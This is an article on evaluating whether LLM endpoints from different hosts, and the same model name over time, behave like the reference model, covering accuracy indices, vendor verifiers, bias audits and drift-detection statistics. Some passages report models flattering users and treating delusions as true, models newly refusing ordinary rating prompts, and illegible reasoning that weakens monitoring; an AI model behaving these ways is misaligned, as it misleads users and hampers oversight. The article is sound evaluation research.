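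The request settings are functionally matched, with every endpoint running at its highest reasoning mode and its largest output and context limits. A host with a low output limit therefore loses points even if its weights are correct. On GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest limits were at most half as accurate as the reference on the academic questions.

The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' pages for *gpt-oss-120b (High)*, *GLM-5.2 (Max)*, *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort)*, *Kimi K3 (Max)* and GLM-5.3. The first three use version 1.0 of the index.

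| Model | Endpoints measured | Accuracy relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 14 | 72% to 101% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Nine at 93% to 100%, two at 73% and 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 97% to 107% |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 95% to 101% |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 | 22 at 95% to 99%, three at 67%, 73% and 77% |

Most hosts of the newer models come close to the reference accuracy, but a few fall short of it by a quarter or more. A host's score on one model poorly predicts its score on another. Together AI reached 77% of the reference accuracy on gpt-oss-120b and 101% on Kimi K3, while Scaleway reached 97% on gpt-oss-120b and 75% on GLM-5.2. DeepInfra's two endpoints for gpt-oss-120b reached 97% and 84%.

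Price and precision labels didn't help much to predict an endpoint's score either. The cheapest GLM-5.3 endpoint cost $0.45 per task and scored 96%, while the most expensive cost $34.52 and scored 67%. Both of Supernova's 4-bit endpoints scored 99%.

These scores can go out of date quickly. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes an earlier comparison in which Artificial Analysis ran the AIME 2025 competition problems 32 times on each host of gpt-oss-120b. Microsoft Azure's median score was 80.0%, because its old version of vLLM ignored the requested reasoning effort and ran the model at medium effort. Microsoft fixed the fault, and within days Azure's score had risen to 93.3%, level with most other hosts.

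A recent listing may also contain old measurements. Artificial Analysis' autumn 2026 listing for gpt-oss-120b shares 13 measured endpoints with an earlier version, and each endpoint has the same percentage in both, so the figures almost certainly come from the same runs. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the near-parity in the table applies to the older weights, because by late November Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max)* listing covered a new release from August and gave no accuracy scores.

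### What "within range" can show

Artificial Analysis calculates a 95% interval for each endpoint's percentage and labels the endpoint "within range" if the interval includes 100%. The rule is reasonable for detecting clear losses, but an endpoint can pass easily when the measurement is noisy, so passing doesn't establish that a host matches the reference.

An equivalence test leads to different conclusions. The table uses invented results and a 5% margin, so an endpoint passes only if its interval lies between 95% and 105%.

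| Endpoint's score | 95% interval | Index's rule | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 92% to 102% | Within range | Inconclusive |
| 98% | 97% to 99% | Outside range | Equivalent |
| 100% | 98% to 102% | Within range | Equivalent |
| 77% | 73% to 81% | Outside range | Clearly worse |

The first endpoint counts as within range even though it could be losing 8% of the model's accuracy, while the second fails with a small but real loss. Readers who care about a particular margin can apply the stricter test to the index's published intervals.

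The problem is greatest for tool calling, which has only three repeats. The interval for the average of K runs extends t × s/√K to each side, where s is the standard deviation of single-run scores and t allows for the uncertainty in estimating s from so few runs. With three repeats, t is 4.30 and the interval extends 2.5s to each side. With ten, t is 2.26 and the interval extends 0.7s, and with 25, t is 2.06 and the interval extends 0.4s.

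Suppose s is one point for both the endpoint and the reference. Each score then has a margin of 2.5 points, and the margin for their difference is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.5 points. If the reference scores 37%, an endpoint could score 33.5%, almost a tenth lower, and still be statistically indistinguishable from it on this test.

More repeats don't make up for a narrow set of questions. Version 1.1 raised the long-context test from 10 to 25 repeats, which makes its interval about 40% narrower, but a third of the index still depends on 25 questions. The interval reflects variation between repeated runs, so it gives little information about how the endpoint would handle other long documents.

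Every endpoint for a model is also compared with the same reference run, so an unusually good or bad run would shift all their percentages together. None of the 25 GLM-5.3 endpoints reached 100%. This could be because every host loses a little accuracy or because the reference run happened to score slightly high. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, six of nine endpoints scored above 100%. A second, independent run of each reference would help distinguish these explanations.

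### Checks designed by vendors

Some vendors publish tests for hosts of their open models. OpenAI includes a compatibility test with the gpt-oss code. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the hosted model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's service does, and whether each call follows the required format. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* adapts the test for another evaluation toolkit.

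The measure of agreement is an F1 score, which combines two proportions: how many of the host's tool calls occur on requests where Moonshot's service also called a tool, and how many of Moonshot's calls the host reproduces. It simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × shared calls / (host's calls + Moonshot's calls)

After the template fixes, the vLLM engineer's copy of Kimi K2 called tools on 1,325 requests and Moonshot's service on 1,274. The published proportions imply that both called tools on 1,086 of the same requests, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 1,086 / (1,325 + 1,274), or 83.6%. That is about as high as a correct host can score, since Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% over several reruns, with a low of 82.7%. Moonshot therefore set the passing score at 80%.

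The results for this version of Kimi K2 in November 2025 show that a host can pass one check and fail the other:

| Service | Agreement (F1) | Tool calls | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Baseline | 1,274 | 100% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Together AI | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| vLLM copy | 83.6% | 1,325 | 76% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84% |

A host can lose points here for lacking Moonshot's "Enforcer" software, even if it runs the published weights correctly. This may explain why six services, including copies running on the unmodified vLLM and SGLang engines, all scored between 72% and 76% on format.

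In 2026 Moonshot AI released a broader verifier with six checks. Before the benchmarks begin, the host has to pass a check that its endpoint enforces the required settings. A five-minute image-reading test then catches gross faults, and long competition problems expose cache and quantization errors that short tests miss. The other three checks cover image processing, tool calls and programming. Moonshot estimates that the full sequence takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. It also gives hosts access to new models before release so they can find faults early.

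### The DeepSeek-R1 case

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, found that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, often lapsed into nonsense before giving an answer. If models routinely reason in text that people can't follow, reading that text becomes a less useful way to monitor them.

Jose had sent R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond three times each, without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4o then rated how illegible the reasoning was. The requests went through OpenRouter, which was allowed to use two hosts, but one host, Targon, answered them all.

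In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) suspected a faulty host because the samples resembled the "token soup" of unrelated words that badly configured R1 endpoints produce, sometimes in final answers as well as in reasoning. Jose recalled that the hosts with legible reasoning were labelled as quantized, which suggested that the nonsense came from the unquantized model. But the published run had apparently used Targon's 8-bit endpoint.

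By the time of the rerun, only Novita and Azure still offered R1 through OpenRouter. nostalgebraist first ran Jose's code on both. Azure's replies often lacked a final answer, apparently because the reasoning had used up the available tokens, so nostalgebraist repeated the run with Novita alone. Novita also appeared to use 8-bit weights.

| | Targon, original run | Novita, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
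| Reasoning rated 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The paper reported a 29.4% share of highly illegible reasoning, which nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce from the saved data. Either way, the difference between the hosts is far too large to be due to chance.

The evidence about accuracy is weaker. Assuming the 300 answers from each host are independent, the 3.9-point gain in correct answers has a margin of ±7.8 points, so it could be due to chance. The 11.5-point fall in incorrect answers, with a margin of ±7.6 points, is better evidence that Targon's service was worse.

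nostalgebraist also looked at the questions on which Targon's reasoning had an average illegibility of at least 7. Targon got 78% of these wrong and Novita 48%. Part of this gap is probably due to the selection, because these are the questions on which Targon's run had gone badly.

The rerun doesn't identify the fault at Targon, and it took place about six months after the original run. DeepSeek no longer offered R1 through its own service, so the results couldn't be compared with those from a vendor endpoint. A reference deployment would have provided stronger evidence, but R1 needs a server with several high-end GPUs.

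Jose called the criticism "pretty convincing" and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he should have compared the model's capabilities at several hosts instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He added that GPT-4o had also scored some reasoning too high because the reasoning was hard to follow, though he considered this a smaller problem.

Some of the paper may survive:

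- Jose thinks the results for the Qwen models depend less on the host, but says he isn't confident of this.
- nostalgebraist's own experience is that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 does become strange on these questions. The rerun therefore undermines the claim about R1 without showing that all models reason legibly.
- Jose still finds the evidence that models make some use of illegible reasoning interesting. In one experiment, with 100 answers to each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall correlation with accuracy.

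In response to the last point, Jose argued that nonsense might help a model reach an answer even if legible reasoning would help it more. nostalgebraist agreed that this was possible and had meant only that the nonsense was no better than legible reasoning. Stopping the model where the nonsense begins and asking for an answer would test whether the nonsense helps at all, but nostalgebraist didn't try this. If the nonsense came from a faulty host, even a finding that it helps would apply more to that host's service than to R1 itself.

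### Equal accuracy and equal behaviour

An evaluator who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the fault at Targon. The two hosts differed in accuracy by less than four percentage points, but one in five of Targon's answers followed highly illegible reasoning. Two endpoints have accuracy parity if they get about the same share of items right, and behavioural parity if they also behave alike in whatever respect the evaluator is studying, such as refusals, tone, tool use or legibility.

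Equal scores can hide different answers and different kinds of mistakes, as comparisons of quantized models have shown. Moonshot found a particularly large difference in behaviour for Kimi K2 Thinking, which called tools on 3,657 of 4,000 requests when hosted by Chutes, compared with 1,958 on Moonshot's own service. A test that checked only the format of the calls at Chutes, 83% of which were correct, would have missed this difference.

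The Endpoint Accuracy Index covers only capabilities. Hosts have good reason to preserve capabilities when they make a service faster or cheaper, because customers compare hosts on capability benchmarks. They have less reason to check whether the same change alters how often the model refuses requests. A good index score therefore helps in choosing a host for a mathematics or programming test, but it is weak evidence that the host is suitable for a study of safety behaviour or rare outputs.

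For the fraud test, the evaluator should run the fraudulent requests on both the reference and the host, then apply her equivalence margin to the refusal rate itself. She should also read a sample of the answers, in case some are nonsense. Statistical tests that compare the outputs directly can also reveal differences she didn't think to measure. If the behaviour is rare or the decision is important, running the whole evaluation on hardware she controls may be easier than showing that a host is equivalent.

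### How far to trust the vendor's own service

Using the vendor's own endpoint avoids many of these problems, because the vendor knows how to configure the model and has a reputation to protect. On the Endpoint Accuracy Index, Moonshot's endpoint for Kimi K3 scored 100% of the reference, and DeepSeek's for V4 Pro scored 107%, the highest of that model's nine hosts. In a 2026 debate about routers, one researcher offered to bet $100 against $1 that, unexpected problems aside, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock would not degrade a model or swap it for another. He later explained that he meant deliberate, unannounced changes.

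The opposing argument is that accidental changes affect an evaluation as much as deliberate ones. During Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025, an evaluator who used only Anthropic's own endpoint would have had worse service than one who used Bedrock or Vertex AI.

In the same debate, users reported that Claude behaved differently depending on how they accessed it. One tried a prompt for which Anthropic had already found that results varied with the sampling setup. Claude answered it correctly every time through Bedrock but only about 70% of the time through Anthropic's API. Another user repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.6 and got stray words, some in other languages, when OpenRouter passed the request to Anthropic, but not when calling Anthropic's API directly.

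These reports concern one unusually sensitive prompt, and they conflict on whether Anthropic's direct API was affected. Users suggested that different chips or how Anthropic assigns requests to servers might be responsible, but nobody established the cause. The reports are a good reason to record the access route and keep it fixed during a comparison, but they aren't evidence that any route generally serves a worse model. Because Claude's weights are private, an outside evaluator can't run a reference deployment to check which route is closest to the model Anthropic intended.

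## Repeating an evaluation later under the same model name

An evaluator can query two hosts on the same day, but she can't query a service as it was on an earlier date, so her only evidence about it is what she saved at the time. Several researchers have repeated a behavioural test under the same model name after intervals of a few weeks to 18 months.

### A startup-funding audit after one year

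Facchini adapted a method for testing employers for discrimination, in which researchers send out applications that differ only in the applicant's name or background. In each request, a language model plays a venture capitalist, reads a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, and replies with a decision and an amount in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university vary. The 36 names cover two genders and six origin groups. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua are the elite universities, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology are their counterparts in the same countries. Pairing each name with each university gives 216 founder profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

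The audit covered four models on September 14, 2025, six models on September 14, 2026, and six models with six different pitches on October 18 and 19, 2026, for a total of 248,400 calls. Only gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated snapshot from OpenAI, was available under the same name for all three runs. The saved prompt files from the two September runs are byte-identical, so a change in wording can't explain any difference between their results.

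The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. Origin effects are relative to white American names, and country effects are relative to US universities.

| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
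| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in the UK | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The first row shows the elite premium, which fell from 16,950 to 12,966 euros over the year.

A joint test of all nine effects showed that they had changed overall by more than chance would explain (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). It is less certain which effects changed. If every call counts as an independent observation, the fall in the elite premium is significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.029). But the calls use only 36 names, and when Facchini treated each name as a cluster, the corrected p-value rose to 0.585 and no single change was significant. The clustered test is right for claims about founders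 in general, because other names might have given other results. The call-level test better fits the narrower question of whether rerunning the audit with the same names would give the same number.

The change was also uneven across university pairs, which the average does not show. Harvard's advantage over Utah fell from €29,269 to €17,629, while Oxford's over Sussex (about €17,000) and Tsinghua's over Harbin (under €5,000) barely changed. This analysis was exploratory, so another audit would need to confirm the result.

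The equivalence margin determines whether the premium counts as having transferred in size. With a margin of 0.20, the two premiums count as equivalent, but that margin would allow the original premium to fall by more than two fifths. With a margin of 0.10, the data don't show equivalence. Facchini chose neither margin in advance.

The October rerun used the same pitch as the September 2026 run and gave almost the same premium, so the lower figure wasn't due to a fault on one day. But for the effects of female, Latinx and Kurdish names, the change over the year was less than twice the change over five weeks, so it could be ordinary variation. There was also only one run in 2025, and if the service behaved unusually that day, the results would look the same as a lasting change.

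### Five weeks with other models

The October runs also show how much four other models changed in five weeks under the same name.

| Model name | Elite premium, September 14, 2026 | October 18, 2026 | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| mistral-large-2512 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
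| claude-fable-5-1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.009 |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model whose premium changed significantly. Its premium changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's did in a year, although Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID. The share of its answers that offered exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. In the October run, the first fifth of the repetitions took 48 minutes and the other four fifths took 18 minutes, which suggests that serving conditions changed partway through. Facchini repeated the evaluation only once for each model, so the results can't show whether Claude's change was lasting or noise.

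GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. Interpreting a change in a model this variable requires several baseline runs. GPT-4.1 was steady over the same five weeks, but that doesn't show how much GPT-5.6 Sol normally varies, because variation differs between models.

### ChatGPT-5 after two months

The most dramatic change involved an alias. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied whether chatbots encourage delusional and conspiratorial thinking. It built on the SpiralBench benchmark, in which another language model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting and suggestible user for 20 turns. Graders look for negative behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and positive ones, such as disagreeing or referring the user to help. They rate the strength of each instance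 from 1 to 3. A model's score is the total strength per turn, averaged over conversations.

In early October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest with 14 opening prompts and compared the results with SpiralBench's original mid-August run on the same prompts. The model name is an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to the GPT-5 snapshot "currently used in ChatGPT". In August the negative score was about ten times the positive one. In October the positive score was higher, by a factor of the same order of magnitude.

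Those figures come from GPT-5's grading. Two human graders also scored the October conversations, and gave 5.05 for positive and 1.95 for negative behaviour. They agreed with GPT-5 on the direction but found a much smaller gap, so the reversal is more trustworthy than its size.

New weights behind the alias are the most likely explanation. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health. But the two runs may have differed in other ways. The October requests went through OpenRouter, while SpiralBench used the vendors' own APIs, and Kimi K2, the simulated user, is itself a hosted model that could have changed. Another alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, scored roughly the same on both dates, which makes some of these explanations less likely. A large change in the simulated user, for example, would probably have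 affected its scores too.

### The same model through the API and the chat interface

Kirgis and colleagues also tested the chat interface that ordinary users see. Research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into chatgpt.com by hand and pasted the replies back. OpenAI presents the two "latest" names as matching the models in ChatGPT, but the scores differed:

| Strength per turn, human graders | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
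|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referrals to help (included in positive) | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

Each column is based on 14 conversations. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 2.0 for GPT-4o's 5.3-point difference in negative behaviour, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5's 0.3-point difference has a standard error of about 0.8 and could easily be noise.

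GPT-5 behaved better than GPT-4o both through the API and in the chat interface, but the size of its advantage differed. GPT-4o's negative score was 6.5 times GPT-5's through the API and 3.3 times in the chat interface. Possible reasons include hidden system prompts, safety filters and ChatGPT's practice of sending some sensitive conversations to a different model. An evaluator who tests the API one year and the chat interface the next therefore can't attribute a difference in scores to the passage of time.

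### A bias that changed in one part

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models about moral dilemmas in opposite ways. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" as often as it answers "no" to "Do you oppose?". Suppose it answers "yes" to the first question 40% of the time and "no" to the second 67% of the time. The contrast is 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27, a pull toward "no". When "yes" is the first option on the page, this contrast has two parts:

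yes/no contrast = pull of the option's position + pull of the word itself

In an appendix on stability, Huang compared the answers claude-sonnet-4-6 gave in June and August 2026 on 768 matched trials. The model name refers to a snapshot, although it has no date. Both sets of requests went through the same command-line program, which added the same text apart from dates and version numbers.

| Measure | June | August |
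|---|---|---|
| Effect of the order of options, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Yes/no contrast, reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Length of reasoning at low effort | 279 characters | 0 characters |

The order effect roughly halved while the yes/no contrast stayed the same to three decimal places. The estimate of the order effect is based on only 11 matched groups, but the effect also fell by 41% to 48% in two larger comparisons. Because the yes/no contrast is a sum, it can stay constant while its parts move in opposite directions. The data don't prove that this happened, since Huang's measure of order is related to the position term in the formula but not identical to it.

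The change in reasoning would affect anyone who ran a test at "low" effort in June and repeated it in August. With the same setting, the model reasoned before answering in June but not in August. It could still reason in August, since at maximum effort it wrote about 80% as much reasoning as in June.

The model also began refusing to rate two dilemmas about a vet during the same period. The refusals also depended on the reasoning settings. In the main study, Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating requests about these dilemmas with reasoning off or at low effort, but none when the request included a fixed reasoning budget. An evaluator who saw a sudden rise in refusals would therefore need to check whether it appeared under all settings.

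Huang also repeated identical prompts with three other configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a dated snapshot name, gave the same answer 98.8% of the time after two weeks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5% of the time after four. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers matched only 85.6% of the time after three to 14 days, but its average position on the dilemmas changed by only 0.001, with an interval from −0.024 to 0.026.

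### Eighteen months of materials predictions

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) covers the longest period, 18 months. It repeatedly tested GPT models on predicting the band gaps of the same materials (the energy an electron needs before it can move freely). Performance varied by 9% for GPT-4, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task.

The results appear under the general names GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which don't show whether the requests used aliases or snapshots. The percentages also include chance variation, so they don't measure drift alone. The study attributes the fine-tuned model's variation to "upstream changes or internal stochasticity". The results still suggest caution with small differences, because a new prediction method that beats GPT-4 by 5% in one month might not do so in another.

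### A GPT-4o effect that fell to exactly zero

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports an effect that vanished within about four weeks. The experiment tests how a language model that judges answers shapes the behaviour of a program that learns from its verdicts:

1. The program picks one of 11 prompting strategies at random, such as "Solve step by step", with a probability given by the strategy's weight.
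2. The model DeepSeek-chat answers a task with that strategy and again with a fixed baseline strategy.
3. GPT-4o chooses the better answer. A win raises the strategy's weight and a loss lowers it.

Liu trained one set of weights on text tasks and another on visual tasks, which the models received as text descriptions. A third set started from the text weights and continued on the visual tasks. The coupling coefficient measures how much the earlier text training affected the outcome:

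γ = ‖w(text, then visual) − w(visual only)‖ / ‖w(visual only)‖

Here w is the list of 11 weights and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. In eight runs in May 2026, γ ranged from 0.74 to 1.74 and averaged 1.176. In eight runs in June with the same protocol, it was exactly zero every time. Both batches requested gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated snapshot, through a proxy service called api2d. Liu calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation".

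A broken pipeline is at least as plausible an explanation. Because the program picks strategies at random, the weights would diverge by chance even if the judge had no preferences. In Liu's baseline with a random judge, the standard deviation of the weights was about 72% of their mean. But γ would be exactly zero if the program never updated its weights, for example because GPT-4o's replies were empty or the script couldn't read them.

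The other results fit this explanation. With qwen-plus as the judge, 83% of 30 runs gave zero but the average was 0.187, so the other five runs must have averaged about 1.1, nearly as much as GPT-4o in May. When DeepSeek-chat judged its own answers, 29 of 30 runs gave zero, and the other one must have been close to 1.0. A fault that disables whole runs would produce this mixture of full-sized effects and exact zeros, whereas a weakening of the judge's preferences would be expected to produce smaller effects. In a separate accuracy test, GPT-4o also produced zeros for accuracy and for the spread of the weights, which Liu excluded as a "data artifact".

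Later results also count against a lasting update to the snapshot. On June 27, Liu ran the same snapshot ten times through a different service, DMXAPI, with two versions of the update rule. None of the runs gave zero, and the averages were 1.25 and 1.01. An update could have been temporary or affected only api2d, but there is no particular evidence of either in the data. The paper describes a DMXAPI run as an official API replication and later says that nobody attempted one, so it is unclear whether any request went directly to OpenAI.

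A positive control in each session could have shown whether the judge was working. The script could have asked GPT-4o to choose between a correct solution and a string of random words, then checked that the verdict was readable and correct. Counting the valid verdicts and weight updates in every run would also have shown whether the program had stopped learning.

To test whether GPT-4o had changed, Liu could have saved the pairs of answers from May and sent them to the judge again in June. This would also have removed DeepSeek-chat, which could also have changed, from the comparison. The published significance test (p < 0.0001) shows that the two batches differ, but not whether a new model or a failed script caused the difference.

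### Which claims survived

The table leaves out the GPT-4o result because its cause is too uncertain.

| Finding | Kind of name | Interval | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 favours elite universities (Facchini) | Snapshot | 12 months | Held | Fell by about a fifth |
| Claude Fable 5.1 favours elite universities (Facchini) | Snapshot | 5 weeks | Held | Rose by about a quarter |
| ChatGPT-5 shows more negative than positive behaviour (Kirgis and colleagues) | Alias | 2 months | Reversed | Changed completely |
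| Sonnet 4.6 is affected by the order of options (Huang) | Snapshot | 7 weeks | Held | Fell by about half |
| Sonnet 4.6 leans toward "no" (Huang) | Snapshot | 7 weeks | Held | Unchanged |
| GPT models predict band gaps with a given accuracy (*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*) | Unclear | 18 months | Not applicable | Varied by 9% to 19% |

The direction of results held up better than their size, and the only reversal in the table occurred under an alias. In Joshi's chess replication, the direction also held, but the size remained uncertain.

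One reason is that most of these effects were initially large. GPT-4.1's elite premium could lose 0.10 and remain clearly positive. Its preference for Han Chinese names fell from only 0.10 to −0.05, although that change could be due to chance. Using the same snapshot name therefore does little to ensure that a small effect keeps its direction. It also doesn't guarantee that the model will keep answering, as Sonnet 4.6's new refusals show.

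These cases can't show how often results change, because researchers chose the models and behaviours for other reasons, and a surprising change is more likely to lead to a paper than a rerun that finds little change.

### What a rerun cannot say about the cause

An evaluator who has kept her prompts, code and settings can rule out some changes on her own side by rerunning the evaluation, but she can't tell whether a different result comes from a change in serving or from new weights. A snapshot name helps only as far as she trusts the vendor's promise to keep the model under that name unchanged.

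The model name in the response isn't enough to answer the question either. Facchini's program didn't save that name in 2025, so the only evidence that the old answers came from GPT-4.1 is the code that sent the requests. The program saved the name in 2026, and the name returned for Claude Fable 5.1 stayed the same while the model's results changed.

Scores from only two dates also can't show when or how a change happened. A gradual shift, a single update and a temporary fault on either date can all produce the same pair of scores. Repeating the evaluation on dates in between would narrow down when a lasting change began.

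A score can stay the same even when the service has changed. An evaluator who tracked only the yes/no contrast of Sonnet 4.6 would have found no difference between June and August, although the model had stopped reasoning at low effort and begun refusing to answer two of the dilemmas.

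## Testing directly whether an endpoint has changed

An evaluator can check whether a service has changed without repeating her whole evaluation. She can send the endpoint short requests unrelated to the subject of her evaluation and test whether the answers still follow the same probability distribution. Some of these tests cost less than a dollar a year when run hourly.

Reading the host's metadata costs even less, but it is a poor guide to behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 "system fingerprint" codes from OpenAI's responses by sending the same request to six model names over two months. The dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163 different codes, the most common of which appeared in only 8.4% of responses, so a new code does not by itself show that the endpoint has changed. The codes were more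 useful for identifying which snapshot an alias pointed to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the two other GPT-4o snapshots.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of completions from the endpoint with a sample from a reference deployment or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. The basic version of their test uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article. It collects an average of ten completions per prompt from each source, at temperature 1 and up to 50 tokens long.

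The test measures the distance between the samples by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two reference completions of the same prompt, q and q′ are two of the endpoint's completions of that prompt, k measures how similar two completions are, and E is the average over all such pairs. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple k that counts the positions where two completions have the same token.

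Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "a small red car" and "a small red bus", and the endpoint answers it with "a small old car" and "a large old car". The two reference answers match in three of four word positions, so their similarity is 0.75. The endpoint's two answers also have a similarity of 0.75. The four mixed pairs, each with one answer from each source, have an average similarity of 0.50. The MMD is therefore 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.50. If both sources had the same distribution, mixed pairs would on average be as similar as pairs from the same source, and the MMD would be close to zero.

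To test whether 0.50 could be due to chance, the evaluator shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two ways both give −0.25. Only one of the three splits gives a value as high as 0.50, so the p-value is 1/3, which is too high to show that the groups differ. With 250 completions on each side, there are enough possible shuffles that the test can produce a very small p-value.

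At that sample size and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical signature in the text). It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the data.

They then tested 31 endpoints that nine hosts offered for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit reference models. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. Its completions were also unusually alike. In the published examples, all three of its completions of a book citation gave the same publisher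 and year, while the reference model varied both. The correct weights would also produce this pattern if the host lowered the requested temperature, so a failed test doesn't prove that the host substituted another model.

A pass also does not prove that the host runs the original weights. Together AI passed every test, even though it was one of only two hosts to disclose a modification likely to affect answers. That modification, quantization, may have been too mild to detect, or the tested endpoints may not have used it. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and the paper states that the company did not learn of the results before publication.

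The method needs only text from the host. One audit with one set of prompts cost at most $0.93, which is cheap for an occasional check but expensive for hourly monitoring of many endpoints.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some hosts return the log probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the whole prompt is the letter "x" and the model writes a single token. The test has four steps:

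1. Send the prompt several times in each of two periods and save the log probabilities.
2. Average each candidate's log probability within each period. If a response doesn't list a candidate, use the lowest value in that response, because the missing value can't be higher.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each candidate, and average these differences over all n candidates.
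4. Shuffle the responses between the periods to see how often chance produces a result at least as large.

The third step gives the test statistic:

S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are candidate i's averages in the two periods. If three candidates average −0.50, −1.20 and −2.40 in the first period and −0.62, −1.14 and −2.28 in the second, S is (0.12 + 0.06 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.10. Log probabilities also fluctuate at an unchanged endpoint, because of the same rounding effects that alter answers at temperature 0. The shuffling shows whether 0.10 is large compared with these fluctuations.

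One arbitrary prompt is enough because fine-tuning or quantization usually alters weights throughout the model. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models and compared three ways of detecting the changes. The score in the table is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

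| Method | Score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The log-probability method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. But when Chauvin and colleagues checked the endpoints on OpenRouter, only 164 of the 710 that responded returned log probabilities.

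**What four months of monitoring found**

The team sent the prompt "x" to 189 endpoints at ten hosts every hour for over four months. For each endpoint, they compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so small changes didn't count.

Researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven hosts, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two were on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so the number of separate events is probably slightly lower.

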